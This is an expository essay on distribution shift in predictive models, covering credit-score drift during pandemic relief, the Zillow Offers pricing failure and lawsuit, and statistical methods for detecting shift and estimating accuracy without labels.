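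Some alarming delinquency figures overstate the problem. By the third quarter of 2023, 15.2% of subprime car-loan balances were at least 30 days late, up from about 12% at the end of 2019 and the highest rate since 2000. Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Credit Score Migration*, point out that the share of people with subprime scores had fallen from about 23% to 18%, largely because the better borrowers in that group had moved to higher scores. If a borrower with a 6% risk moves from a group averaging 12% to a group averaging 2.5%, the average rises in both groups, although nobody's risk has changed.

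Driscoll and colleagues therefore recalculated the 2023 rates using each borrower's score from late 2019. The subprime car-loan rate was then 10.4% instead of 15.2%, while the overall rate was 3.5% either way. A lender that took the 15.2% as a measure of how much borrowers in general had deteriorated would have been badly misled.

Car loans made early in the pandemic had the opposite problem, because their low delinquency rates made the models look good. The Federal Reserve (2022) found that lenders had made far fewer car loans than usual to people with low scores, and suggested that this drop partly explained the low delinquency rates.

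Lenders that used machine learning were exposed to the same problem wherever they relied on credit files. A more flexible model can find new patterns in a payment history, but it cannot determine from that history whether someone could have paid during a payment pause. Data from outside the credit file, such as income and spending, might help. Bholat and colleagues mention that British lenders were starting to use such data, but in their survey they did not compare the results with those of ordinary credit scores.

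The average score from FICO, the best-known American scoring company, peaked at 718 in April 2023 and had slipped to 714 by October 2025, according to AFSA's *FICO Data* (2026), a summary from a lenders' trade association. FICO (2026) attributes the decline to student loan repayment and mortgage delinquencies. The decline was uneven, with a record 48.1% of consumers scoring 750 or higher.

The drop was much steeper for borrowers who had stopped paying their student loans. Fortune (2026) reports that more than seven million of them had a new delinquency on their records in 2025, which lowered their scores by 62 points on average. While those loans were paused, lenders could not tell from these borrowers' credit files who would struggle when payments resumed.

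According to WRTV's *National credit score average falls 2 points amid payment struggles*, FICO found in autumn 2025 that delinquencies had risen since 2021 by 24% on car loans, 48% on bank cards and 58% on mortgages. The 2021 baseline is misleading because pandemic relief was still holding delinquencies down that year. Even after the 58% increase, AFSA describes mortgage delinquencies as slowly rising to pre-pandemic levels.

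### Whether scores still ranked borrowers

Defenders of credit scores can argue that scores are meant only to rank borrowers by risk, and that lenders are responsible for estimating the default rate. Figures from Driscoll and colleagues, which use each borrower's score from a year earlier, allow a rough test of this defense for car loans in the third quarter of 2023.

| Score group | Share of balances | Delinquency rate | Share of balances, 2019 scores | Delinquency rate, 2019 scores |
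|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime (below 620) | 16.9% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 10.4% |
| Near prime (620–719) | 28.5% | 2.6% | 31.6% | 2.5% |
| Prime (720 or higher) | 54.6% | 0.3% | 44.4% | 0.4% |

The newer scores still clearly ranked balances by risk, despite the changes to their inputs. Subprime balances were about 50 times as likely to be late as prime ones. With the newer scores, the subprime group made up 17% of all balances and about 74% of late ones. With the 2019 scores, it made up 24% of all balances and about 72% of late ones.

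This test is not demanding, however, because a score that is almost four years old is easy to beat, and groups 100 points wide would hide a good deal of misranking within them. Some misranking is likely, because the scores of homeowners in forbearance rose by an average of seven points more than those of other homeowners, even though some of those in forbearance were making no payments.

A conventional credit score also ranked borrowers less accurately during the recession of 2007 to 2009. *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) compared the score with a deep learning model, year by year, among current borrowers. The score's rank correlation with later defaults dropped sharply during the recession, while the deep learning model's stayed stable. The researchers built that model themselves, so the comparison needs independent confirmation, but the drop in the conventional score's correlation does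 not depend on their model's quality.

Most lenders needed more than a perfect ranking of borrowers. A bank that approves everyone with a score above 640, and sets interest rates and reserves for those loans, is relying on the default rate at 640. The scores had a long record of ranking borrowers well, but that record had never guaranteed the default rate at a given score.

### When lenders relied on the score alone

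During the pandemic, governments changed the relation between credit histories and defaults. Lenders had changed it themselves before the 2008 crisis, partly because of how investors used credit scores. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, studied subprime mortgages issued from 1997 to 2006, when the share that lenders sold on to investors (securitization) grew from about 30% to almost 85%.

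Investors could check a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, but not what a loan officer had learned in an interview, such as whether the applicant's job was secure. Lenders that kept their loans had a reason to find this out, while lenders that sold them were paid for what investors could see.

Suppose 100 applicants have the same score, but 80 have a 5% risk of default and 20 have a 30% risk. A careful loan officer identifies the 20 by asking questions and turns them away, so 5% of borrowers default. If the lender stops asking questions and accepts everyone, 10% default. The score still describes each applicant as well as before, but a model fitted to the earlier loans now predicts half the actual defaults.

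In a 2009 draft, Rajan and colleagues report that credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, so other information about the borrower seems to have mattered less over time. They fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later ones. The model predicted that about 6% of the loans made in 2004 would default within two years, but 13.9% did. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and small down payments, for whom an interview would have been most useful.

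Falling house prices do not seem to explain all of the error, because the model also predicted too few defaults for loans made from 2001 to 2004, when prices were rising. The team refitted the model on a moving window and gave it the actual change in house prices over the two years after each loan, which no lender could have known. About half of the error remained. They also fitted a model to some of the early loans and tested it on loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitization grew rapidly, and its average error was close to zero.

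These tests indicate that lenders' behavior probably caused a large part of the error. The study could not isolate this effect because it had no data on how many loans each lender sold. Mortgage models have also underpredicted defaults in periods with almost no private securitization, so models can fail in this way for other reasons.

### What lenders could know in 2020

The best warning sign about the scores was the text of the CARES Act, because its reporting rule showed which input would become unreliable. Every lender that granted relief had to apply the rule, and by April 1, 2020 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, had issued a statement explaining it, according to CDIA's *CARES Act FAQs* (2022). The credit files also contained enough information to find many of the affected borrowers, since Kowalik and colleagues used them to identify households that had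 stopped paying but were still reported as current.

In April 2021, Goodman and colleagues wrote that payment history had probably become a less reliable signal. They expected the gains in scores to reverse when relief ended, unless employment recovered strongly or something else kept borrowers paying. In May, newspapers reported a similar warning from the Fed. Both warnings came before or around the time lenders made the mid-2021 loans that later did badly.

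Lenders were cautious at first. Goodman and colleagues found that the lowest-scoring 25% of applicants were much less likely to get new credit in 2020 than before, although lenders had relaxed somewhat by the end of the year. The size of the error became clear only after borrowers had had time to miss payments on the 2021 loans.

Banks had less advance evidence that their loss models would fail. They knew about the relief law before their allowances peaked in June 2020 and could have suspected that it would weaken the link between unemployment and defaults. But they had no earlier episode from which to estimate the effect, and they did not know how often Congress and the government would extend the aid.

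## Zillow Offers

Zillow's website shows an estimated current value, the Zestimate, for homes across the United States. In April 2018 the company also began buying homes, through a business called Zillow Offers, and it told investors that its experience with pricing algorithms gave it an advantage. In November 2021 it decided to close the business after agreeing to buy thousands of homes for more than it expected to sell them for.

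Zillow had a track record of estimating a home's current sale price, but its profit depended on what the home would sell for months later and on which owners accepted its offers. Similarly, credit scores had a long record of ranking borrowers, but lenders needed default rates.

### From an estimate to an offer

An owner who wanted to sell asked Zillow for a price online. Zillow estimated the home's current value, forecast what it would sell for three to six months later, subtracted its costs and a margin, and made a cash offer. If the owner accepted, Zillow repaired the home and put it up for sale. Companies that work this way call themselves iBuyers, short for "instant buyers", and give owners a quick and certain sale.

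Zillow deliberately kept its margin small. Zillow's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), an appeal to the US Supreme Court, explains that the company wanted to handle as many sales as possible and that customers would have gone elsewhere if it had tried to make much on each home.

An offer could be wrong because Zillow misjudged the home or because it misjudged the market. If the valuation is too high by a fraction a and the forecast of price growth is too high by a fraction b, the expected resale price is too high by

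(1 + a)(1 + b) − 1 ≈ a + b.

Suppose Zillow buys 10,000 homes at $400,000 each. If its valuation errors are typically 7% but unrelated to one another, they mostly cancel out, leaving an average error of about 0.07%. An error in the price growth forecast doesn't cancel out, because it affects every home bought in the same months. If prices end up 3% below the forecast, Zillow loses $120 million, and buying more homes would increase the loss.

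The loss also grows with the time Zillow holds a home, so a delay in repairs can make a tolerable forecast error serious. If the model predicts that prices will rise by 1.5% a month and they rise by 0.5%, prices will be 2.9% below the forecast after three months, 5.8% after six and 9.4% after ten.

### Error rates with and without a listing price

In 2021 Zillow reported that the Zestimate's median error was about 2% for homes on the market and about 7% for homes off it, meaning that half of the estimates in each group were within that margin of the eventual sale price.

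Most of the difference comes from the listing price. Suppose the algorithm values a home at $372,000 from public records, which do not show that the owner has put in a new kitchen. An agent who has seen the kitchen lists the home at $405,000. The algorithm then uses the listing price to raise its estimate to $403,000, and the home sells for $400,000. The error has dropped from 7% to less than 1%, but the agent supplied the missing information.

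Zillow Offers usually dealt with owners who had not yet listed their homes, so the 7% figure was more relevant. It may overstate the error in the offers, because Zillow's pricing analysts also reviewed homes before the company bid on them. But 7% of a $400,000 home is $28,000, which is a lot for a business with a small margin. Neither published figure measured how well Zillow could forecast prices several months ahead.

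### When owners choose which offers to accept

Valuation errors cancel out only if they don't affect which homes the company buys. An offer can be written as V + e, where V is what the home is worth and e is the error. Even if e averages zero over all offers, it averages above zero over the homes the company buys, because owners are more likely to accept when e is high.

For example, suppose an iBuyer makes offers on 1,000 homes, each worth $400,000, with the following invented acceptance rates.

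| Error in the offer | Offers | Share of owners who accept | Homes bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| −5% | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| 0% | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| +5% | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| +10% | 200 | 60% | 120 |

The offers are right on average, but the company overpays by an average of 6.9% on the 210 homes it buys. It can correct this by lowering all its offers, but it will then buy fewer homes. The next table shows the effect of lowering or raising every offer by five percentage points, assuming that 80% of owners accept an offer 15% above the home's value and none accept one 15% below.

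| Change to all offers | Owners who accept | Average overpayment on homes bought | Total overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points lower | 9% | 2.8% | $1.0 million |
| None | 21% | 6.9% | $5.8 million |
| 5 points higher | 37% | 10.4% | $15.4 million |

Raising the offers by five points increases purchases by 76% and multiplies the total overpayment by 2.7. The company overpays by an average of 8.4% on the 160 extra homes and pays five points more for the 210 homes it would have bought anyway.

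Economists call this adverse selection. A test on past sales cannot reveal it, because those homes sold on the open market, where nobody was choosing whether to accept the algorithm's price. Once owners can choose, the company is more likely to end up with a home that has noisy neighbors than with a quieter one that has the same recorded features. The relation between recorded features and value is therefore different among the homes it buys than in the test data, a concept shift caused by the offers themselves.

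Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022) found in *Why is Intermediating Houses So Difficult* that a simple hedonic model, which adds up the value of a home's recorded features, explained iBuyers' prices well. The companies earned a spread of about 5% between buying and selling, and they favored places where homes sell quickly and algorithms price them accurately. Matvos told the radio reporters Vanek Smith and Ma that iBuyers concentrated on cities such as Phoenix, Atlanta and Las Vegas, which have many standardized homes in a narrow price range. The researchers conclude that because iBuyers buy quickly, they miss features that an algorithm cannot easily capture, and that owners who know about those features take advantage of this.

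The researchers also built a model of the housing market to see how accurately an iBuyer has to value homes. One of them writes for Columbia Business School that an error of just above 5% can be enough to attract problem homes and make iBuyers' market share collapse. That is below the 7% error Zillow gave for off-market homes, though the exact threshold depends on the model's assumptions.

### The events of 2021

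Much of what outsiders know about Zillow Offers in 2021 comes from a shareholder lawsuit. Judge Thomas Zilly summarized the shareholders' allegations in an August 2024 order that lets them sue as a group, reprinted in Zillow's *Appendix* (2026) to its Supreme Court petition. According to the shareholders, Zillow had a target of 5,000 purchases a month but was falling behind its competitors by early 2021, so it started a program called Project Ketchup. Purchasing managers allegedly began adding "overlays" of up to 7% to the algorithm's prices, and purchases more than doubled in one quarter. The company also allegedly ordered fewer repairs and cut contractors' pay, so many contractors did less work for it or stopped altogether.

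Zillow told investors in August that the growth came from strong demand and better pricing models, including a new neural-network version of the Zestimate. From July to September, it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021).

On October 18, Zillow confirmed a Bloomberg report that it would stop making new purchases for the rest of the year. It blamed a backlog of renovations and shortages of labor and supplies. On October 31, analysts at KeyBanc Capital Markets reported that 66% of the homes Zillow was selling were listed for less than it had paid. The next day, Bloomberg reported that Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021).

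The company announced the closure on November 2. In its quarterly results, Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million and expected another $240 million to $265 million in losses, mostly on homes it had not yet taken over. It planned to cut about a quarter of its staff. It held around 9,800 homes and had agreed to buy 8,200 more, according to RISMedia (2021). Zillow's shares fell by 32% in two days.

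Zillow's October explanation was incomplete, but the backlog seems to have been real. In November Zillow again blamed limited capacity when its home business brought in about $1.2 billion in revenue instead of the $1.45 billion it had forecast. At its third-quarter sales rate, Zillow would have needed almost ten months to sell 9,800 homes, but it was supposed to forecast prices only three to six months ahead.

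### Were prices impossible to forecast?

Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, said when he announced the closure that the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". In 2026 the company's lawyers said that home prices had risen so fast that Zillow adjusted its algorithm to avoid offering too little. When the rise slowed dramatically in the summer of 2021, they said, the same adjustments made its offers too high.

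For example, suppose an algorithm trained on completed sales values homes 4% too low in a fast-rising market, so staff add 4% to every offer. When price growth slows, the algorithm's values are only 1% too low, and the offers become 3% too high. As with the epidemic forecasts, a correction that suits a steady trend causes errors when the trend changes.

Opendoor, the largest iBuyer, had much better results during the same slowdown. From July to September 2021, it reported buying about 15,000 homes, over 50% more than Zillow, and selling about 6,000. Its gross profit was about $200 million and its net loss was $57 million, while Zillow's home business lost $422 million before tax. The two companies bought different homes, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that an iBuyer could have priced homes well enough to get through that summer.

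A year later, after mortgage rates had risen sharply and home prices had begun to fall, Opendoor lost more than $900 million in a single quarter. Its good results in 2021 showed that it could cope with slower price growth, but prices had not yet fallen. Barton's explanation therefore seems exaggerated for 2021, although he was right that the business was riskier than its earlier results suggested.

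### Did managers raise the offers to buy more homes?

The shareholders argue that Zillow overpaid on purpose, or at least put volume ahead of accuracy. Their best evidence is that the average overpayment Zillow disclosed in November, 5% to 7%, matches the alleged overlays, which went up to 7%. Zillow sold homes for an average of about $387,000 that quarter. Overpaying by 5% to 7% on a home at that price comes to $19,000 to $27,000, which would have used up a typical iBuyer's entire 5% spread.

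The match is suggestive, but other explanations also fit the numbers. Seven percent was the largest overlay, so the average was presumably smaller. If so, something else must account for the rest. In the invented example above, six months of slower growth produced a 5.8% error without any overlay. Adverse selection could also have contributed. Separating these causes would require the algorithm's original price, the overlay and the resale price for each home, and only Zillow has those records.

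Both sides agree that staff used overlays to change the algorithm's prices, but they disagree about why. The reason matters a great deal for judging the managers but less for judging the track record. Either way, the algorithm's accuracy no longer described the prices Zillow was paying, because the Zestimate's record came from tests of the algorithm and not of the system that set those prices.

Overriding a model can be justified. Banks adjusted their loss estimates by judgment during the pandemic because their models had stopped working, and an algorithm that lags behind a rising market may well need a correction. But an override needs its own test. Zillow could have applied the overlays to a random half of its offers and compared the two halves' acceptance rates and, later, resale prices. It could also have set each overlay to lapse on a fixed date unless someone renewed it.

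### Was the business badly designed?

A third explanation is that Zillow Offers was a poor business even with a good model. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes the company telling shareholders that it would become consistently profitable only at a large scale, which would take too much capital and make its earnings too volatile.

Zillow's accounts support this view. Its Homes segment lost $118 million before tax in the first half of 2021, while prices were rising fast and an iBuyer could gain just by holding homes. Start-up costs may explain part of that loss. But if a company earns a margin of a few percent and buys thousands of homes in the same months, one mistaken forecast can erase its whole profit. Buying more homes does not reduce this risk, because they are all exposed to the same mistake.

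Buchak and colleagues also compare homes with cars, which dealers have traded successfully for much longer. Cars are more alike, easier to price and quicker to sell, while a home usually stands empty until the dealer finds a buyer.

The three explanations are compatible, but the design of the business probably mattered most, because it determined how much damage an error could do. A 5% error that would hardly matter to someone looking up a Zestimate out of curiosity was enough to eliminate Zillow Offers' small profit. The slowdown and the overlays together caused an error of about that size, though outsiders cannot determine how much each contributed.

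### The shareholders' lawsuit

No court has decided which account is right. Judge Zilly refused to dismiss most of the case, and his 2024 order decided only that the shareholders could sue together. A federal appeals court upheld that order in September 2025. It wrote that Zillow's earlier statements "may have obscured how Zillow's pricing model misfired", but it did not find that they had. On October 5, 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear Zillow's appeal. A trial was due in September 2027 (Beck, 2026, *Judge Sets 2027 Trial For Zillow Home-Flipping Investor Suit*).

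Three weeks after the Supreme Court's refusal, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to end the case (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). The company expects insurance to cover about $48 million. It admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement still needs a judge's approval, which would end the case without a court ruling on the disputed claims.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
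| Zillow paid more for homes than it could expect to get back | Zillow announced this in November 2021 |
| Staff adjusted the algorithm's prices by hand | Both sides agree |
| The adjustments were as large as 7% | Shareholders allege this |
| The purpose was to buy more homes | Shareholders allege this; Zillow says it was keeping up with rising prices |
| Cuts to contractors' work and pay caused the backlog | Shareholders allege this; Zillow blamed shortages of labor and supplies |
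| Zillow deceived its shareholders | Zillow denies this; no court has decided |

Another online home-selling company faced a suit similar to the one against Zillow. In January 2026 a federal judge in Arizona approved its $39 million settlement with retirement funds over the company's statements about an AI pricing algorithm, according to *Investors, Online Home-Selling Company Reach $39M Settlement In Stock-Drop Suit* (Mealey's, 2026).

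### Signs before the closure

The study by Buchak and colleagues first appeared in December 2020, eleven months before the closure. Amit Seru, who co-wrote it, was not surprised when Zillow Offers failed, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, where he teaches. The study was public and described how an algorithm with a small error can attract the wrong homes. But it applied to every iBuyer, including Opendoor, so it gave no particular reason to expect Zillow to fail in 2021.

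The overlays were a much more specific sign. Zillow knew from the moment managers introduced them that it was paying more than its algorithm recommended, but investors did not know this. Zillow said in court that it first disclosed the overlays on November 9, 2021, a week after announcing the closure.

Home price growth slowed in the summer, while Zillow was buying homes faster than ever. The company tracks home prices nationwide and publishes its own index, so it was better placed than almost anyone to notice. Outsiders could also see the slowdown, but they did not know how much future price growth Zillow had built into its offers.

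Zillow could also see what share of owners accepted its offers. A rise in that share can mean either that owners like the service or that the offers are too generous. In the example above, acceptance rises from 21% to 37% when the company raises its offers by five points, and it would rise similarly if the offers stayed the same while the homes' true values fell by a similar amount. In August, Zillow treated the growth in purchases as good news about its models. Comparing offers with the latest sales of similar homes nearby would have helped show which interpretation was right.

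The most direct public evidence was the difference between what Zillow had paid for its homes and what it was asking for them. An outsider could work this out for each home from sale records and Zillow's listings. Zillow's lawyers say that news reports and other analysts had covered the pattern of homes listed for less than Zillow had paid before KeyBanc published its 66% figure on October 31. The appeals court thought that few investors had known about it until then. Zillow set the asking prices itself, so it knew about the pattern before any analyst did.

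## Detecting a shift before outcomes are known

Zillow found out what a home was worth only when it resold the home, and a lender may wait two years to see which borrowers default. Until then, the only data available for checking the model are its inputs and predictions. Several statistical tests compare these with older data. They detect some kinds of shift well, but no test of this kind can detect others.

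### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Lenders mostly use the population stability index. According to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, they periodically test whether clients' attributes still have the distribution they had when the lender built its scorecard. To calculate the index, a lender divides the scores, or any other input, into bins. If eᵢ is the share of old cases in bin i and aᵢ is the share of new ones, then

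PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ).

In this invented example, applicants' scores have risen.

| Score band | Share when the lender built the model | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Second | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Fourth | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Highest | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.135 |

A common rule of thumb is that values below 0.1 indicate stability and values above 0.25 indicate a major change, so 0.135 would call for a closer look. The index doesn't show the direction of a shift, and would also be 0.135 if the new shares ran from 30% in the lowest band to 10% in the highest. The rule of thumb also doesn't account for sample size. With five bands and only 40 new applicants, random variation alone gives an index of about 0.1 on average.

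The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does not need bins. For every value, it compares the share of old cases at or below that value with the share of new cases, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. In the table, the two lowest bands contain 40% of the old applicants and 25% of the new ones, a gap of 15 percentage points. With about 165 applicants in each group, a gap that large would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

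A model with 100 inputs needs 100 of these tests, and if nothing has changed, about five will raise a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each test raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.05% instead of 5%. Detecting the same 15-point gap then takes about 370 applicants in each group.

Testing inputs one at a time can miss a change in how they combine. For example, heart rate and temperature might each have the same distribution as before but no longer rise together. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases instead. It uses a measure of similarity that is 1 for two identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones:

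Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the difference between old cases and new ones. Its square is the average similarity between two old cases, plus the average similarity between two new cases, minus twice the average similarity between an old case and a new one.

If nothing has changed, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. To find out how large the result could be by chance, the tester shuffles the old and new cases together many times and recalculates it after each shuffle.

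A tester can also train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, using half of each set for training and the other half for testing. If the classifier is right significantly more than 50% of the time, the inputs differ. Recht and colleagues' best network achieved 53.1% on CIFAR-10, which would be borderline significant on 1,000 held-out images. This method also identifies the cases least like the old data for staff to examine.

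### Which method detected the most

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these methods on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They added noise to test images, rotated, shifted and enlarged them, and made tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. They also removed images of one class, which is a label shift. They varied the strength of the changes, altered 10%, 50% or all of the images, and ran the tests on samples of 10 to 10,000 images.

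They also tried simplifying the images before testing them. In one version, they ran Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the probabilities that an ordinary image classifier gave each class. The table shows the share of simulated shifts that each method detected.

| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
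| Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The tests on class probabilities did best overall, and a deployed classifier already produces those probabilities. But the results varied widely between shifts. These tests detected strong noise every time with 10,000 images, but weak noise only 10% of the time. They detected the removal of images from one class 7% of the time with 200 images and 70% with 10,000. A hospital or lender will often have too few cases to detect a modest shift.

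### Estimating how common the outcome has become

If only the frequency of the outcome has changed, a model's predictions are enough to estimate the new frequency. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) presents a method for doing this that works even with a biased or badly calibrated model.

The hypothetical alert from the first section has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. At hospital B, it produces alerts for 1,070 of 10,000 patients, or 10.7%. If π is the unknown share of patients who are ill, then

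0.107 = 0.80 × π + 0.10 × (1 − π),

so π = (0.107 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 1%.

The hospital can therefore predict, before it has any diagnoses, that only 7.5% of the alerts will be correct. With more than two possible outcomes, the method solves one such equation for each outcome.

The denominator is the difference between the alert rates of ill and healthy patients. If the two rates are equal, the equation has no unique solution, and if they are close, the estimate is unstable. At Michigan, Epic's first sepsis model produced alerts for 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of the others, so the denominator would be only 0.16. If the alert rate among patients without sepsis rose by one percentage point, the estimated share of patients with sepsis would rise by about six.

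The method also depends on ill and healthy patients each looking the same as before. Suppose 1% of hospital B's patients are ill, but its scanner raises the false alert rate from 10% to 17%. Then 17.6% of patients trigger alerts, and the formula gives an estimate that 11% are ill.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence or disagreement

Most classifiers give a probability with each answer. If these probabilities are well calibrated, their average equals the model's accuracy, so a model that is 90% confident in half of its answers and 70% confident in the rest should be right 80% of the time. But neural networks are usually overconfident, and recalibrating them on old data does not guarantee that they will be calibrated on new data.

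In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) estimate a model's accuracy on new cases from a confidence threshold instead of average confidence. If the model is right on 90% of the old test cases, they find the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed. If only 78% of the new cases exceed that level, they estimate an accuracy of 78%. In their tests, which included ImageNetV2, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

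A single threshold can mislead when one class is rare, because models tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) therefore adjust the confidence separately for each class, which also lets them estimate sensitivity, precision and AUC. In tests on six tasks, they report that estimation errors were lower than with the best earlier methods, by 43% for real-world classification and by more than 50% for outlining structures in images. These reductions are relative, so a hospital would still need to know how large the absolute error could be.

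Another approach uses several neural networks. When different models' accuracy on new data is plotted against their accuracy on old data, the points often lie on a line, as they did for ImageNet. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that for neural networks, the share of cases on which two models agree often follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a tester can fit the line from agreement and use it to predict accuracy on the new data.

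For example, suppose pairs of networks that agree on 90% of the old images agree on 80% of the new ones, and pairs that agree on 70% of the old images agree on 56% of the new ones. The line is then new = 1.2 × old − 28, and a network that is 80% accurate on the old images should be about 68% accurate on the new ones. If the agreement figures do not fall on a line, the tester knows not to use the method. Its developers found the pattern in many datasets but do not claim it is universal. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically when to expect the pattern in one simplified type of model. Agreement can also mislead if all the networks have learned the same shortcut, because they may then agree on wrong answers.

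Choosing between models may be easier than estimating how accurate each one is. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks six chest X-ray models at new hospitals without using labels. The best rank correlation with true performance was 0.943, which for six models means two adjacent models were swapped. The paper still calls estimating performance on unlabeled data an open problem.

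### Why inputs alone cannot be enough

Suppose a lender receives exactly the same mix of applications in two years, but 5% of the applicants would default in the first year and 10% in the second. A test that uses only the applications cannot detect this change, however well designed the test or large the sample, because it must give the same result in both years. The same is true of tests that use the model's scores, its confidence or its disagreements with other models, because all of these are calculated from the applications.

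Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without assumptions about the model, one can determine its accuracy on new data only if the old data and the new inputs together leave just one possible P(y|x), the relation of outcome to input. This problem remains even when the inputs have visibly changed. Suppose hospital B knows only that its alert rate is 10.7%, compared with 17% at hospital A. The table shows what follows under a label shift and under a covariate shift.

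| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an alert | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Patients who are ill | 1% | 7.2% |
| Alerts that are correct | 7.5% | 47% |
| Patients the model gets wrong | 10.1% | 7.8% |

In the first column, ill patients and healthy patients each trigger alerts at the same rate as before. In the second, a patient with an alert is as likely to be ill as before. The observed alert rate is consistent with both columns, so the hospital has to judge which is more plausible from what it knows about the disease and its patients.

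How the hospital can estimate a model's accuracy before outcomes are known depends on what it assumes about the shift. Under label shift, it can use the method of Lipton and colleagues. Under covariate shift, it can reweight its old results to match the new mix of inputs. For example, if a model is right for 95% of patients under 65 and 80% of older ones, its accuracy is 92% when a fifth of the patients are older and 86% when three-fifths are. Reweighting works only if the old data included patients like the new ones. The methods based on confidence and agreement assume that the relation between those measures and accuracy stays roughly the same.

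Such assumptions are still needed when the new inputs resemble the old ones. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a theorem by Ben-David and Urner about learning a rule for a new place from old cases with known outcomes and new cases without them. Even when the old and new inputs are close, no method can succeed reliably with far fewer cases than the square root of the number of possible inputs. If each input consists of 40 yes-or-no answers, that is about a million cases. In the theorem's setting, a single new case with a known outcome would be enough.

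A few known outcomes can be more useful than many inputs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a small number of true labels with many machine-generated ones. This method can limit the rate of false alarms without assuming a particular kind of shift.

### Alarms for harmless changes

A test can also correctly detect a shift that does no harm. Rabanser and colleagues tested a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one range of angles and then from another. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate. The tests also detected a shift between the training and test images of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, apparently because the sixes in one set leaned slightly more to the right. The researchers suggest checking whether a shift is harmful by having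 someone label the cases that look most unlike the old data and measuring the model's accuracy on them.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. They used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare 500 recent images at a time with 500 older ones, using both the images and a classifier's predictions for 14 findings. The test detected the first wave of covid-19 after a delay, but the classifier's AUC hardly changed.

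Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor inputs as well as accuracy, though the shift that set off the alarm did not noticeably lower the model's AUC. The AUC may be the wrong measure here, because none of the 14 findings used to calculate it was covid-19 and the labels came from software that read the radiologists' reports. The researchers warn that a shift can make such software less accurate too. They also did not correct for running the test repeatedly, so some false alarms were to be expected.

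The tests were much more sensitive to increases in some groups of patients than in others. In experiments with 4,000 images in each set, replacing 5% of the new images with X-rays of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to raise an alarm, but it took 30% for patients over 65. With 500 images, the test never detected an increase in the share of men, even when the team replaced half of the images. A small hospital may need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

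In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), alarms more often coincided with worse predictions. The team built a model to predict death in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, and applied MMD to its predictions. The test detected a shift when they moved the model from community hospitals to academic ones, but not in the other direction. It also detected changes in the number of BNP and D-dimer blood tests one hospital performed, after which the model's AUC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12. It did not detect a switch to a more sensitive troponin test. It also found no shift over the pandemic as a whole, but did find one in April 2020 when applied to two-week windows.

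Subasri and colleagues also retrained the model whenever the test raised an alarm, and report that this increased the AUC during the pandemic by 0.44 over leaving the model unchanged. Since an AUC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model's AUC would have been at most 0.56, hardly better than chance. That is hard to reconcile with the smaller losses elsewhere in the study, so the 0.44 figure needs confirmation.

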